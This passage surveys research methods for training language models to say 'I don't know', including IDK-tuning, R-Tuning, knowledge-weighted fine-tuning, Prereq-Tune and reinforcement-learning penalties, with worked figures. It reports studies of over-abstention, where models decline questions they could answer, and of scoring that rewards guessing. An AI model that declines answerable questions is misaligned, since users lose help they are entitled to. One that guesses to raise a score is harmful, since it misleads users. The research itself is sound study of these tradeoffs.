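L = −(1 − λ) log p_right − λ log p_IDK

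If the right token is already the most likely one, λ is zero and the first part becomes the ordinary loss. The loss also includes a penalty, −log(1 − p_IDK), which lowers the probability of the IDK token when the model has the right answer.

Suppose that when the model reaches Marwood's birthday, it gives "23" a probability of 0.1 and its top prediction, "15", a probability of 0.4. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4), or 0.375, so the target is 0.625 on "23" and 0.375 on the IDK token. The push on each score is the target minus the current probability. The score for "23" is pushed up by 0.525, compared with 0.9 in ordinary training. The IDK token's score is pushed up by almost 0.375 if its probability starts near zero, and the score for "15" is pushed down by 0.4, as usual. The model still learns the date, though more slowly, and it also learns to give the IDK token more probability at that point.

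A model that already gives "23" a probability of 0.9 would have the whole target on "23" and a penalty for using the IDK token. The same sentence thus gives the two models different targets, so fixed text doesn't always mean fixed targets. Because the text contains the answer and the model has to predict each token before the update, every training step also tests what the model knows. No one has to write "I don't know" into the corpus or forecast which facts the model will learn.

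This test is cruder than the ones researchers use to measure knowledge, because it checks a single token in a single context. Like the size of the ordinary loss, it can't distinguish a fact the model doesn't know from a free choice between words such as "large" and "big". Cohen and colleagues suggest future versions could apply the loss only to selected tokens, such as names.

### How the IDK token can win

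With the cap at 0.5, at least half of the probability in every target stays on the right token. Cohen and colleagues say that this stops the IDK token from ever being a better prediction than the right one. That is true of each target on its own, but a model that can't tell two cases apart learns the average of their targets. If the two cases have different right tokens, the IDK token can have a higher probability in that average than either of them.

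Suppose a model knows none of the birthdays of thirty botanists, each born on a different day of the month. If each target is split as in the example, a different day gets 0.625 each time, while the IDK token always gets 0.375. The model minimizes its average loss by giving each day about 0.021 and the IDK token 0.375. The IDK token is then about 18 times as likely as any single day, so a model that always picks its most likely token will abstain.

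The formula behaves oddly when the model gives all thirty days exactly the same probability. The right day then ties for most likely and λ is zero, so the step counts as a correct prediction and pushes the IDK token down. In practice, one day will usually be slightly more likely than the others, which gives the IDK token some weight. Once the IDK token becomes the most likely token, p_max in the formula is its own probability, and λ rises toward the cap. With thirty equally likely days, training settles when the IDK token has a probability of about 0.48 and each day has about 0.017. Sampling from this model would still produce a date about half the time.

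### What IDK-tuning achieved

Cohen and colleagues tested the method mainly on Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, which they trained further on about a billion tokens. One test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. GPT-4 rewrote each question as an incomplete sentence for the model to finish.

They compared IDK-tuning with methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. A confidence threshold withholds an answer if the probability of its first token is too low. P(True) has the model judge whether its own answer is true. The semantic-entropy method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and gives an answer only if one group contains more than half of them. In the table, precision is the percentage of given answers that were correct, and recall is the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The last column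 is calculated from precision and recall.

| Method on PopQA | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, always answering | 35.5 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| P(True) | 40.3 | 29.0 | 43.0 |
| Confidence threshold | 64.6 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.7 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| IDK-tuning | 78.1 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

IDK-tuning removed more than 90% of the wrong answers, but it also lost 15 of the 35.5 right answers per 100 questions. That is 42% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as small. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model that answered only what it knew would also withhold. The tradeoff was much better on TriviaQA, where recall stayed at 52.0% and wrong answers fell from 48 to about 20 per 100 questions.

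Two methods that require no training also achieved most of the improvement on PopQA. At nearly the same recall, the confidence threshold left about six more wrong answers per 100 questions than IDK-tuning, and semantic entropy left about four more. This fits the evidence that a base model's probabilities already contain much of the information about what it knows. IDK-tuning lets the model express that information in a single reply.

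To check that the extra text wasn't responsible, the researchers trained another copy of Mistral on the same sample with the ordinary loss. It scored 35.2 on PopQA, about the same as before. They also tried moving a constant share of the target to the IDK token, regardless of how far the right token's probability was below the top token's. That version abstained more often on questions the original model could answer, which supports the idea that targets work better when they depend on what the model knows.

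Among 200 of the tuned Mistral's wrong completions, 68.5% repeated the original model's wrong answer, so tuning left many confident mistakes uncorrected. In another 9%, the original model had answered correctly. In 16%, the tuned model abstained in ordinary words such as "unknown", although the loss had trained it to abstain only with the special token.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a later method that fine-tunes a model to abstain on facts to which it gives low probability, without checking whether its answers are right. Across six models, the researchers detected no difference between this and training on labels that mark which answers are correct. But the method has similar trouble with confident mistakes, which low probability can't flag, and it also fails on the rare names where most hallucinations occur.

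### When the token takes over or starts too low

Without safeguards, the new loss made models put most of their probability on the IDK token everywhere. The cap and the penalty prevented this in most runs. The two smallest models, Pythia models with 70 and 160 million weights, still got worse at predicting text in general, and their probabilities drifted toward an even spread over the vocabulary. At its worst, the 160-million-weight model got no predictions right. Both models recovered only partly.

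Cohen and colleagues traced this to the new token's starting probability, which was so small in these two models that the computer rounded it to zero. This made the loss and the updates extremely large. In the next larger model, the probability was still below 5 in a billion, but it was high enough to avoid this problem. At 5 in a billion, moving 0.375 of the target to the token adds about 7.2 to the loss, which is large but manageable.

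The researchers suggest starting the token at a higher probability. For models that can pause for extra computation, *Catch Your Breath* (2025) raises the score of a similar "don't know" token before fine-tuning, because pretraining has not taught the models to use it. *Mem-π* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, also found that the starting probability matters. A model that began with about an even chance of abstaining settled on a stable rate within about 100 steps, while one that began near zero recovered slowly and never reached the same rate.

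This problem might not arise if the IDK token were in the vocabulary from the first step of pretraining. An untrained model with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives each token a probability of around 1 in 50,000, which is thousands of times higher than 5 in a billion.

### Training from the first step

Cohen and colleagues started from pretrained models partly to save money, but also because λ is computed from the model's probabilities, which therefore had to be informative already. Their experiments show that a model can learn to express doubt from ordinary text after it has learned most of its facts, but not that it can learn both together. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists IDK-tuning as a way to fine-tune models to abstain, alongside another method that uses a dedicated rejection token.

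Early in pretraining, a model gets almost every token wrong, so nearly every target would shift some weight to the IDK token. The model might first learn to predict that token everywhere, through the same averaging as with the thirty birthdays. It might then recover, because λ falls to zero wherever the right token is the most probable, and the penalty then pushes the IDK token's probability down. The model could still learn rare facts more slowly, because their tokens would get only part of the target weight until it had nearly learned them. Cohen and colleagues list training from scratch as future work, and no one seems to have published such a run with their loss.

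The closest later work, *LaCy* (Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues, 2026), studies which tokens a small model should learn during pretraining and which it should delegate to a larger model, a document or a database by producing a special call token. It finds that the loss helps to predict where the model will make a mistake but isn't enough to decide what to delegate. For example, the loss can be high when several wordings would be acceptable, even though the model needs no help. Delegating and abstaining both depend on the model detecting that it lacks something, so a loss for training one might be adapted to the other.

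### Using the model's mistakes to teach it facts

A training target can depend on the model's predictions without teaching the model to abstain. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) use a model's likely mistakes to teach it the right answers. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. In their example, a corpus contains a thousand statements that one brand's shoes are red for every statement that another brand's are blue. The model may learn that shoes are red and ignore the brand.

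To find such mistakes, the researchers use beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. They collect the wrong answers that a model favors for each type of question, keep the twenty most frequent, and pair each question's right answer with five of them. They then train the model with the ordinary loss on the true statement plus a preference loss, which rewards making the right answer more probable relative to the wrong one.

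The preference loss, known as direct preference optimization or DPO, is:

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(p_right / p⁰_right) − log(p_wrong / p⁰_wrong)])

The probabilities marked with a zero come from a frozen copy of the model made before this training, σ is again an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the researchers set β to 0.1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. The loss can fall even when the right answer becomes less likely. For example, if the right answer becomes half as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.616. Partly to prevent this, Liu and colleagues add the ordinary loss, which rises whenever the true statement becomes less likely.

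They applied the method to base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The table gives accuracy on PopQA in percent.

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 16.3 | 23.7 |
| Preference loss only | 9.7 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary loss only | 30.0 | 38.5 | 13.4 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.6 | 50.2 |

The preference loss lowered accuracy on PopQA when the researchers used it alone, but raised accuracy when they combined it with the ordinary loss. On a second set of facts, from Wikidata, the preference loss helped even when used alone. Training with both losses raised the PopQA accuracy of Qwen3 14B, the largest model they tried, from 19.4% to 63.4%.

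These figures are weak evidence of how the models would do on questions outside the training set. The researchers trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, nearly the whole collection, and then tested on PopQA, so the scores probably measure mainly how well the models memorized the answers. Some other skills also got worse. Qwen3 4B fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 on school mathematics, though it improved on a harder mathematics test. Plain supervised fine-tuning lowered the BBH score much further, to 4.0.

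Liu and colleagues believe the models already held many of these facts in a weak form. Their example is Yungay, a town in Peru. When they asked what it was the capital of, the right answer, "Yungay Province", ranked 29th among the model's fifty candidates. But that answer repeats a name from the question, so the model could have included it without having stored anything about the town.

Despite the method's name, the training took place in a continued stage after the original pretraining, and it required a list of questions with known answers. Liu and colleagues chose to teach facts because they think that training a model to say "I don't know" only conceals its errors and can make it decline too often. A model that knows more facts needs to abstain less often, but no model can learn every fact that people will ask about. After training, Qwen3 14B still got more than a third of the PopQA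 questions wrong, and the method hadn't taught it to say when it didn't know.

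## Labelling questions by testing the trained model first

The simplest way to match training targets to a model's knowledge is to test the model after pretraining. A developer collects questions with known answers, asks the base model each one several times, and checks the replies. The training target for each question is the correct answer if the model is usually right, and "I don't know" otherwise. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these targets as usual.

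Suppose we ask two base models for Ines Marwood's birthday ten times each. The first answers 23 May 1931 eight times, so its training target is that date. The second gives that date once and nine other dates, so its target is "I don't know". Nobody had to predict what either model would learn in order to choose these targets. Kang and Gekhman used labels like these in the experiments where models learned to abstain selectively.

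### Choosing the cut-off

The developer still has to choose a cut-off for "usually right". Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions. It is right all ten times on 300 of them, eight times on 150, five times on 150, twice on 150 and never on 250. Suppose also that fine-tuning works perfectly, so the model abstains on every question below the cut-off and answers the rest as accurately as before.

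| The developer keeps the answer if | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 525 | 475 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 1 of 10 attempts is right | 525 | 225 | 250 | 0 |
| At least 5 are right | 495 | 105 | 400 | 30 |
| At least 8 are right | 420 | 30 | 550 | 105 |
| All 10 are right | 300 | 0 | 700 | 225 |

The last column measures over-abstention. Raising the cut-off from one to five prevents 120 wrong answers and loses only 30 right ones. Raising it from five to eight prevents 75 wrong answers and loses 75 right ones, and raising it from eight to ten prevents 30 and loses 120. The best cut-off depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which testing the model can't determine.

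Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate. A model with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly will get at least five of ten right about 37% of the time. A model with a 20% chance will fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. If the developer stops at five attempts, it will fail all of them 33% of the time.

### How the method developed

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". It measured what a model knew about itself but did not change how the model replied.

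R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues published in 2024, uses the model's test results to decide its training answers. As *Purging the Gray Zone* describes it, the method sorts questions by whether the model answers them correctly, replaces the answers the model got wrong with "I don't know", and then fine-tunes the model on these questions and answers. Another version keeps the right answer and adds an expression of doubt after it.

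Meta used a similar step for its Llama 3 models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write factual questions about them. It then sampled the model's answers and had Llama 3 check them against the passage. Where the answers were informative but consistently wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training target. Starting from pretraining passages finds facts that the model has seen but not retained, such as a birthday mentioned once in a newspaper.

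### Weighting each example by how well the model knows it

A single cut-off groups a question the model gets right once in five attempts with either the questions it always gets right or the ones it never does. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead varies how much each example counts in training. The researchers, from Naver Cloud and two Korean universities, call this knowledge-weighted fine-tuning.

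They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small base model, each question five times, with three freshly chosen worked examples in each prompt. If k of the five answers were right, they multiplied the loss on that question by (k + 1)/6. The weight ranged from one sixth for a fact the model never recalled to 1 for a fact it always recalled.

When all five answers were wrong, the researchers also added an IDK token after the correct answer. For a model that never recalls Marwood's birthday, the target would be "23 May 1931" followed by that token. Training still pushes the model toward a date it doesn't know, though only a sixth as strongly as usual, and teaches it to mark the date as doubtful. Adding the token worked better than replacing the whole answer with it. Users can also block the token to get an ordinary answer.

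The labels depended heavily on how the answers were graded. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the model never exactly matched the expected answer on 40% of the questions. When another model judged the meaning of the answers, that share fell to 14%. The judge agreed with a human annotator on about 93% of answers, while exact matching agreed on only 63–71%. Strict matching would therefore have put the IDK token on many questions that the model could answer in slightly different words.

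The researchers compared their method with R-Tuning, using the same IDK token for both. The published rates imply the following outcomes per 100 test questions. A marked answer is one followed by the token. HaluEval contains general questions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Test and method | Right, unmarked | Right, marked | Wrong, marked | Wrong, unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, R-Tuning | 15 | 15 | 62 | 7 |
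| HaluEval, knowledge-weighted | 26 | 3 | 40 | 31 |
| MedQA, R-Tuning | 5 | 15 | 72 | 8 |
| MedQA, knowledge-weighted | 15 | 4 | 41 | 40 |
| SciQ, R-Tuning | 36 | 29 | 26 | 9 |
| SciQ, knowledge-weighted | 60 | 2 | 8 | 29 |

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning marked far fewer right answers as uncertain than R-Tuning did, and a larger share of the answers it marked were wrong. But it also left many more wrong answers unmarked, 31 per 100 on HaluEval against 7 for R-Tuning. Much of the difference therefore looks like a change in the cut-off for marking an answer. R-Tuning is too cautious for someone who wants answers to science questions, since it marks 29 right answers along with 26 wrong ones. For medical questions, 40 unmarked wrong answers out of 100 could be much worse than too many warnings.

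The weights help explain this pattern, because every example with an IDK token has the minimum weight. On HaluEval, these examples make up 48% of the training set but only about 19% of the total weight. When the researchers gave all examples equal weight, the model marked 22% of its right answers on HaluEval, twice as many as with the weights.

Overall accuracy fell slightly. On HaluEval it was 29.8%, compared with 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and on SciQ it barely changed. The IDK token seems to have caused the drop, because a version with the weights but no token averaged 39.2% over the three tests, compared with 38.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 37.0% for the full method.

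The researchers also compared their method with SEAL, which Lei Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Like IDK-tuning, SEAL moves part of the target to an IDK token when the model's top prediction is wrong. Its accuracy was 27.9% on HaluEval, about two points below the knowledge-weighted model, and the same on SciQ. SEAL was about four points lower on two tests outside the training data.

On a combined score for accuracy and abstention, however, SEAL equalled or beat the knowledge-weighted model on four of the five tests. Let C be the share of answers that are right and unmarked, A the share that are right but marked, and B the share that are wrong and marked. The score is the average of (C + αB)(C − αA) as α goes from 0 to 1, which works out as:

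score = C² + C(B − A)/2 − AB/3

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* warns that this score is hard to interpret for SEAL, because any SEAL reply containing the token counts as wrong, which makes A zero. We can still use the formula to calculate how often SEAL abstained. On HaluEval, C is 0.279 and the score is 0.113 (11.3 on the paper's scale of 100), so B must be about 0.25. SEAL therefore abstained on about 25 questions in 100 and gave unmarked wrong answers to about 47. The knowledge-weighted model had the same score but gave only 31 unmarked wrong answers per 100 questions.

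### Leaving out the borderline questions

Some labels are wrong because the model made a lucky guess or gave the right answer in a form the grader rejected. *Purging the Gray Zone* deals with these by removing questions near the boundary from the training set.

The researchers first tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two models already trained to follow instructions, on 10,000 trivia questions. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. The probe draws a flat boundary between activity that usually accompanies right answers and activity that usually accompanies wrong ones. Near the boundary, the two kinds overlap heavily.

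The researchers applied the probe to further questions and kept only the quarter that lay farthest from the boundary. The target was the correct answer for questions on the "known" side and "I don't know" for those on the other side. The labels for this second set therefore came from the probe, and the researchers did not check whether the model had answered each question correctly.

The table gives each fine-tuned model a score out of 100, which combines how well it answered questions the original model had got right and how well it abstained on those the original had got wrong. The middle row shows the result of using the probe's labels without removing any questions.

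| Training method for Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Probe labels, all questions | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| Probe labels, farthest quarter only | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

The filter helped on all four tests, three of which used different kinds of question from the training set. The gains over R-Tuning were smaller with Qwen3 8B, from 0.5 to 2.9 points. So three quarters of the available questions added little or were harmful, at least with these labels.

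In a simpler filter that needs no probe, the developer samples ten answers to each question and keeps only the questions where all ten are right or all ten are wrong. In the earlier example, this would leave 550 of the 1,000 questions. These are cleaner training examples, but users will still ask the other 450, and the model's cut-off will fall somewhere between the two extremes, at a point the examples don't set.

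### The abstention data in K2-Horizon

Some sets of "I don't know" labels are made without testing a model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and how the developers made their abstention data.

They first collected passages from public sources. A language model wrote factual questions and answers from each passage, and further checks removed questions that were badly formed or that the passage did not support. A reviewing model then replaced an answer with [IDK] if it depended on a particular product, record or version, or on an unspecified date. Examples include the calories in a product and a current statistic with no date. The reviewing model kept the answers to questions about general facts and clearly dated historical facts.

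These labels depend on the question, not on what the model knows. The reviewer saw the question, the answer, the evidence and details of the source, but no test results from the model that would train on the data. The reviewer would keep the date of Marwood's birthday as the answer because it is a settled historical fact, whether or not K2-Horizon could recall it, and would label a question about the calories in an unspecified cereal [IDK] for a model of any size.

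The next step does depend on what a model knows. The developers had a model write four responses to each question, with a prompt that allowed it to abstain. They kept responses that were fully correct or abstained, and discarded the rest. If the model sometimes recalled Marwood's birthday and sometimes abstained, both kinds of response could enter the training set. The account of the abstention data does not identify this model. If it was not the one being trained, its abstentions reflect a different model's knowledge.

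### Controlling what the model knows

A developer can choose what to teach a model instead of measuring what it knows. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) do this with invented facts in Prereq-Tune, the method they describe in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*.

The method uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. One adapter learns facts about invented people from many paraphrased statements. The researchers then freeze it and train a second adapter on top for a task such as answering questions. Because the first adapter already contains the facts, the second does not need to make them up. The researchers then remove the first adapter and keep the second, hoping the model will draw on its real knowledge in the same way.

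To teach abstention, they make several versions of the first adapter. One version might learn an invented botanist's birthday, while another learns other facts about her but not that one. The target answer is her birthday if the first version is attached and "I don't know" if the second is. Since the question is the same in both cases, the model has to use what is in its weights to choose the right reply. This also covers cases where the model recognizes a person but lacks the fact, which questions about wholly unfamiliar names leave out.

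The researchers have to invent the facts, because a model might already have learned a real fact in pretraining even if the adapter isn't trained on it. They can also vary how many paraphrases the adapter is trained on. In one experiment, they used an intermediate number to teach replies that began "I think it might be".

There is good evidence that the second adapter learns to use whatever knowledge is present. In a separate test of question answering, the researchers used two new fact adapters that contradicted each other. For example, one might make a person an astrophysicist and the other an architect. The model's answer matched whichever adapter was attached about 95% of the time, though it had not seen these people or adapters while learning to answer.

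Learning the facts first helped a lot with biographies. After training directly on invented biographies, Llama 3 8B got 15.4% of its claims about real people right, compared with 32.7% after training on real biographies. With Prereq-Tune, also on invented biographies, it got 45.3% right. These results support Schulman's worry about fine-tuning on facts that a model doesn't know, although forgetting could again explain part of the lower accuracy.

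The gains in abstention were much smaller. The researchers compared Prereq-Tune with a baseline that labeled real questions in the manner of R-Tuning:

| Test result (%) | Labels from testing the model | Prereq-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions answered correctly | 53.2 | 54.9 |
| Known questions wrongly declined | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| Unknown questions declined | 85.3 | 85.6 |

The model declined a third of the questions it knew, even though the researchers had near-complete control over the training facts. Wrong labels therefore cannot be the only cause of over-abstention. Known facts may also be easier to tell from unknown ones when the facts are invented, because the adapter has seen either many paraphrases of a fact or none, while pretraining leaves many facts partly learned.

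### When the labels no longer fit

Labels made by testing a model describe only that model at the time of the test. If a developer reuses them for another model, they become fixed targets again.

Suppose two models of the same size each know 600 answers out of 1,000, but share only 500 of them. If the developer labels the questions by testing the first model and then trains the second on them, 200 labels will be wrong. In 100 cases, the second model will train on an answer it doesn't know, and in another 100 it will learn to decline a question it could answer. If the second model is instead larger and knows the first model's 600 answers plus 200 more, 200 labels will again be wrong, but all of them will teach it to decline questions it could answer. The developer therefore can't tell from a model's total score alone whether old labels will suit it.

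Training the same model further causes the same problem, for example when a developer pauses pretraining to label questions and then resumes. Fine-tuning on the labels can also cause it. In knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, the target for an unknown fact includes the correct answer, so the model might learn Marwood's birthday from the same example that teaches it to mark her birthday as doubtful.

Training on new facts can also weaken abstention in general. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) taught existing assistants about invented future events, such as natural disasters and a World Cup in 2034. They then asked about future events the training had not covered, and about details it had left out, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The right response to both kinds of question was to abstain.

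Llama 3.1 8B Instruct originally abstained on 82.9% of these questions. After training only on news articles covering 150 new facts, it abstained on 1.4%, even though the articles contained no instruction to answer everything.

Zheng and colleagues restored abstention with a second stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some pairs favored the right answer over an abstention, and others favored an abstention over an invented answer. When the researchers raised the share of the second kind from 10% to 50%, abstention rose by "nearly 53%" and accuracy on the new facts fell by 6.2%.

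The paper doesn't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes, but its other results suggest percentage points. Every abstention rate it reports for this setting is a multiple of 1/70, which suggests a test of 70 questions. A rise of 52.9 points would then mean that the model declined 37 more of the 70 questions it should decline. A fall of 6.2 points would mean that it got 22 more of the 353 questions in the accuracy test wrong or left them unanswered. How good this trade is depends on how often users ask each kind of question.

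The order of training also mattered. The researchers combined these pairs with a general collection of preferred and rejected answers. The final model abstained on only 2.9% of the test when they alternated between the two collections at every step, but on 82.9% when they alternated in longer blocks. They suggest that mixing at every step diluted the examples of abstention. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that correct labels will produce the right behavior, or that the behavior will last through the next stage of training.

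### Self-knowledge or a habit of phrasing

A model that abstains more often after this training may have learned to check what it can recall, or it may have learned which kinds of prompt usually get "I don't know". Two results from the knowledge-weighted model are some evidence that it learned to check. On test questions it had not trained on, it used the IDK token less often the better the base model knew the answer. And when the researchers put a passage with relevant facts in the prompt, the share of right answers on HaluEval that it marked as doubtful fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. But the wording of a question often suggests that its subject is obscure, so the model could have learned part of the first result's pattern from wording.

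Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that the prompt can strongly affect whether a model abstains. They gave three commercial models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. In one response, the model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

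When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. They conclude that the models could answer but declined because of a bias. That conclusion is only partly justified, because guessing between true and false gives 50%. A model that could solve 32% of the problems and guessed on the rest would also score 66%, so the models may have had good reason to abstain on about two thirds of them. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer, so they weren't choosing it only because it was available.

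The effect mostly disappeared on multiple-choice tests of science, medicine and general knowledge, where the models picked "Unknown" in at most 2.5% of cases. A logic problem supplies all its premises in the prompt, so a model that abstains on one is assessing its reasoning rather than its memory. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about facts such as Marwood's birthday.

The researchers also compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, to see how training affects this behavior. One was the base model, one had supervised fine-tuning, and one had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into token probabilities and measured how much the extra option raised the probability of "Unknown". The increase came in the later layers. It was largest in the supervised model, smaller in the base model and smallest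 in the model trained with reinforcement learning.

This fits the idea that supervised examples strengthen a habit of phrasing, though the base model already had some of it. Ling and colleagues suggest this happens because some training examples use "I don't know" for questions nobody could answer, and others use it for questions that are too hard for the model. Both use the same words, so the model gets the same training signal. K2-Horizon's labels could add to this confusion, since they teach abstention mainly on questions that leave out necessary details.

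The problem may be smaller in larger models. Among small versions of Google's Gemma 4, those trained to follow instructions chose "Unknown" more often than the base models, but the gap nearly disappeared in the versions with 26 and 31 billion weights. The larger base models chose "Unknown" more often than the smaller ones, while the larger instruction-trained models chose it less often.

The comparison of Olmo models measured how strongly an extra option raised the probability of one word. A model could score low on that measure by ignoring the option even when it should have used it, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced better judgment about when to abstain.

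## Rewarding the model's own answers with reinforcement learning

Labels made by testing a model go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring each answer after the model gives it. To train a model on Ines Marwood's birthday this way, a developer needs the correct date and a rule for scoring replies. The developer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the model should give the date or say "I don't know", which depends on how often the model currently gets the date right.

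### How the penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is better than the zero it gets for abstaining when:

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the model's expected reward if it is right more than half the time. The threshold rises to 0.75 with a penalty of 3 and to 0.9 with a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a blind guess among 365 dates raises the expected reward.

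The penalty therefore settles the choice of cut-off, which testing a model leaves open. Take the earlier example of a model that makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions:

| The model answers | Right | Wrong | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 525 | 475 | 525 | 50 | −900 |
| Those it gets right at least once in ten | 525 | 225 | 525 | 300 | −150 |
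| Those it gets right at least five times | 495 | 105 | 495 | 390 | 180 |
| Those it gets right at least eight times | 420 | 30 | 420 | 390 | 330 |
| Those it always gets right | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Most recent experiments apply such scores with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes replies that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

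Suppose two models are each asked the birthday question eight times, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The first gives six right answers and one wrong one, and abstains once. The second gives one right answer and five wrong ones, and abstains twice.

| Reply | Push in the first model | Push in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right date | +0.54 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | −0.90 | +0.71 |
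| Wrong date | −2.33 | −0.71 |

Training on the same question with the same rule makes the first model less likely to abstain and the second more likely to. If the second model later learns the birthday, training will start to make it less likely to say "I don't know", and no one will have to relabel the question.

The rule rewards abstaining when the model's chance of being right is low, but the model still has to detect when that is. Suppose it knows 12 of 30 botanists' birthdays but can't tell which 12. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, answering all 30 scores −6, so it does best to abstain on all of them, including the ones it knows.

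### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the tests that developers use to compare models. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however low the model's confidence in its answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing errors.

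They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the rule above rearranged. Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A model could then adjust to each test without having to guess the penalty for errors.

OpenAI's post about the paper gives an example from the GPT-5 system card, the company's safety report on that model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model has higher accuracy, but if each right answer earns 1 point, each wrong answer loses 1, and abstaining earns 0, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

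Some newer tests penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, has 6,000 questions and subtracts the percentage answered wrong from the percentage answered right. A program that always abstained would score zero. At launch, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8. The score reflects both knowledge and restraint, so a model can raise it by learning more facts without getting any better at abstaining.

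One reply to Kalai and colleagues is that accuracy tests need not discourage developers from teaching a model to abstain, because the test prompt can include an instruction to guess. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their training made Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, abstain much more often. When they then required it to answer every question in PopQA, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before the training. But many tests don't include that instruction, and a developer who uses right-or-wrong scoring as the training reward will still teach the model to guess.

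*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two versions of Qwen3-14B from an early phase of its experiments, one trained with a penalty for errors and one without. On trivia questions scored with a penalty for errors, the version trained with the penalty averaged 0.034 points per question and the other averaged −0.133.

### What happens when abstaining beats a wrong answer

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest version of the rule, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The models already followed instructions before this training, which used factual questions from the CRAG collection. Another language model graded the answers. The table shows results in percent for Llama 3.1 8B when it had to answer from memory. The abstention figures are 100 minus the right and wrong percentages.

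| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Supervised, correct answers throughout | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| Supervised, "I don't know" on questions the model failed | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for wrong answers and abstentions | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for wrong answers only | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The last method removed 63% of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only 1.4 percentage points, from 40.1%. Qwen2.5 7B lost more right answers, which fell from 30.6% to 24.9%, while its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a version of the test that supplies retrieved documents, so it is weaker evidence of what the model remembers.

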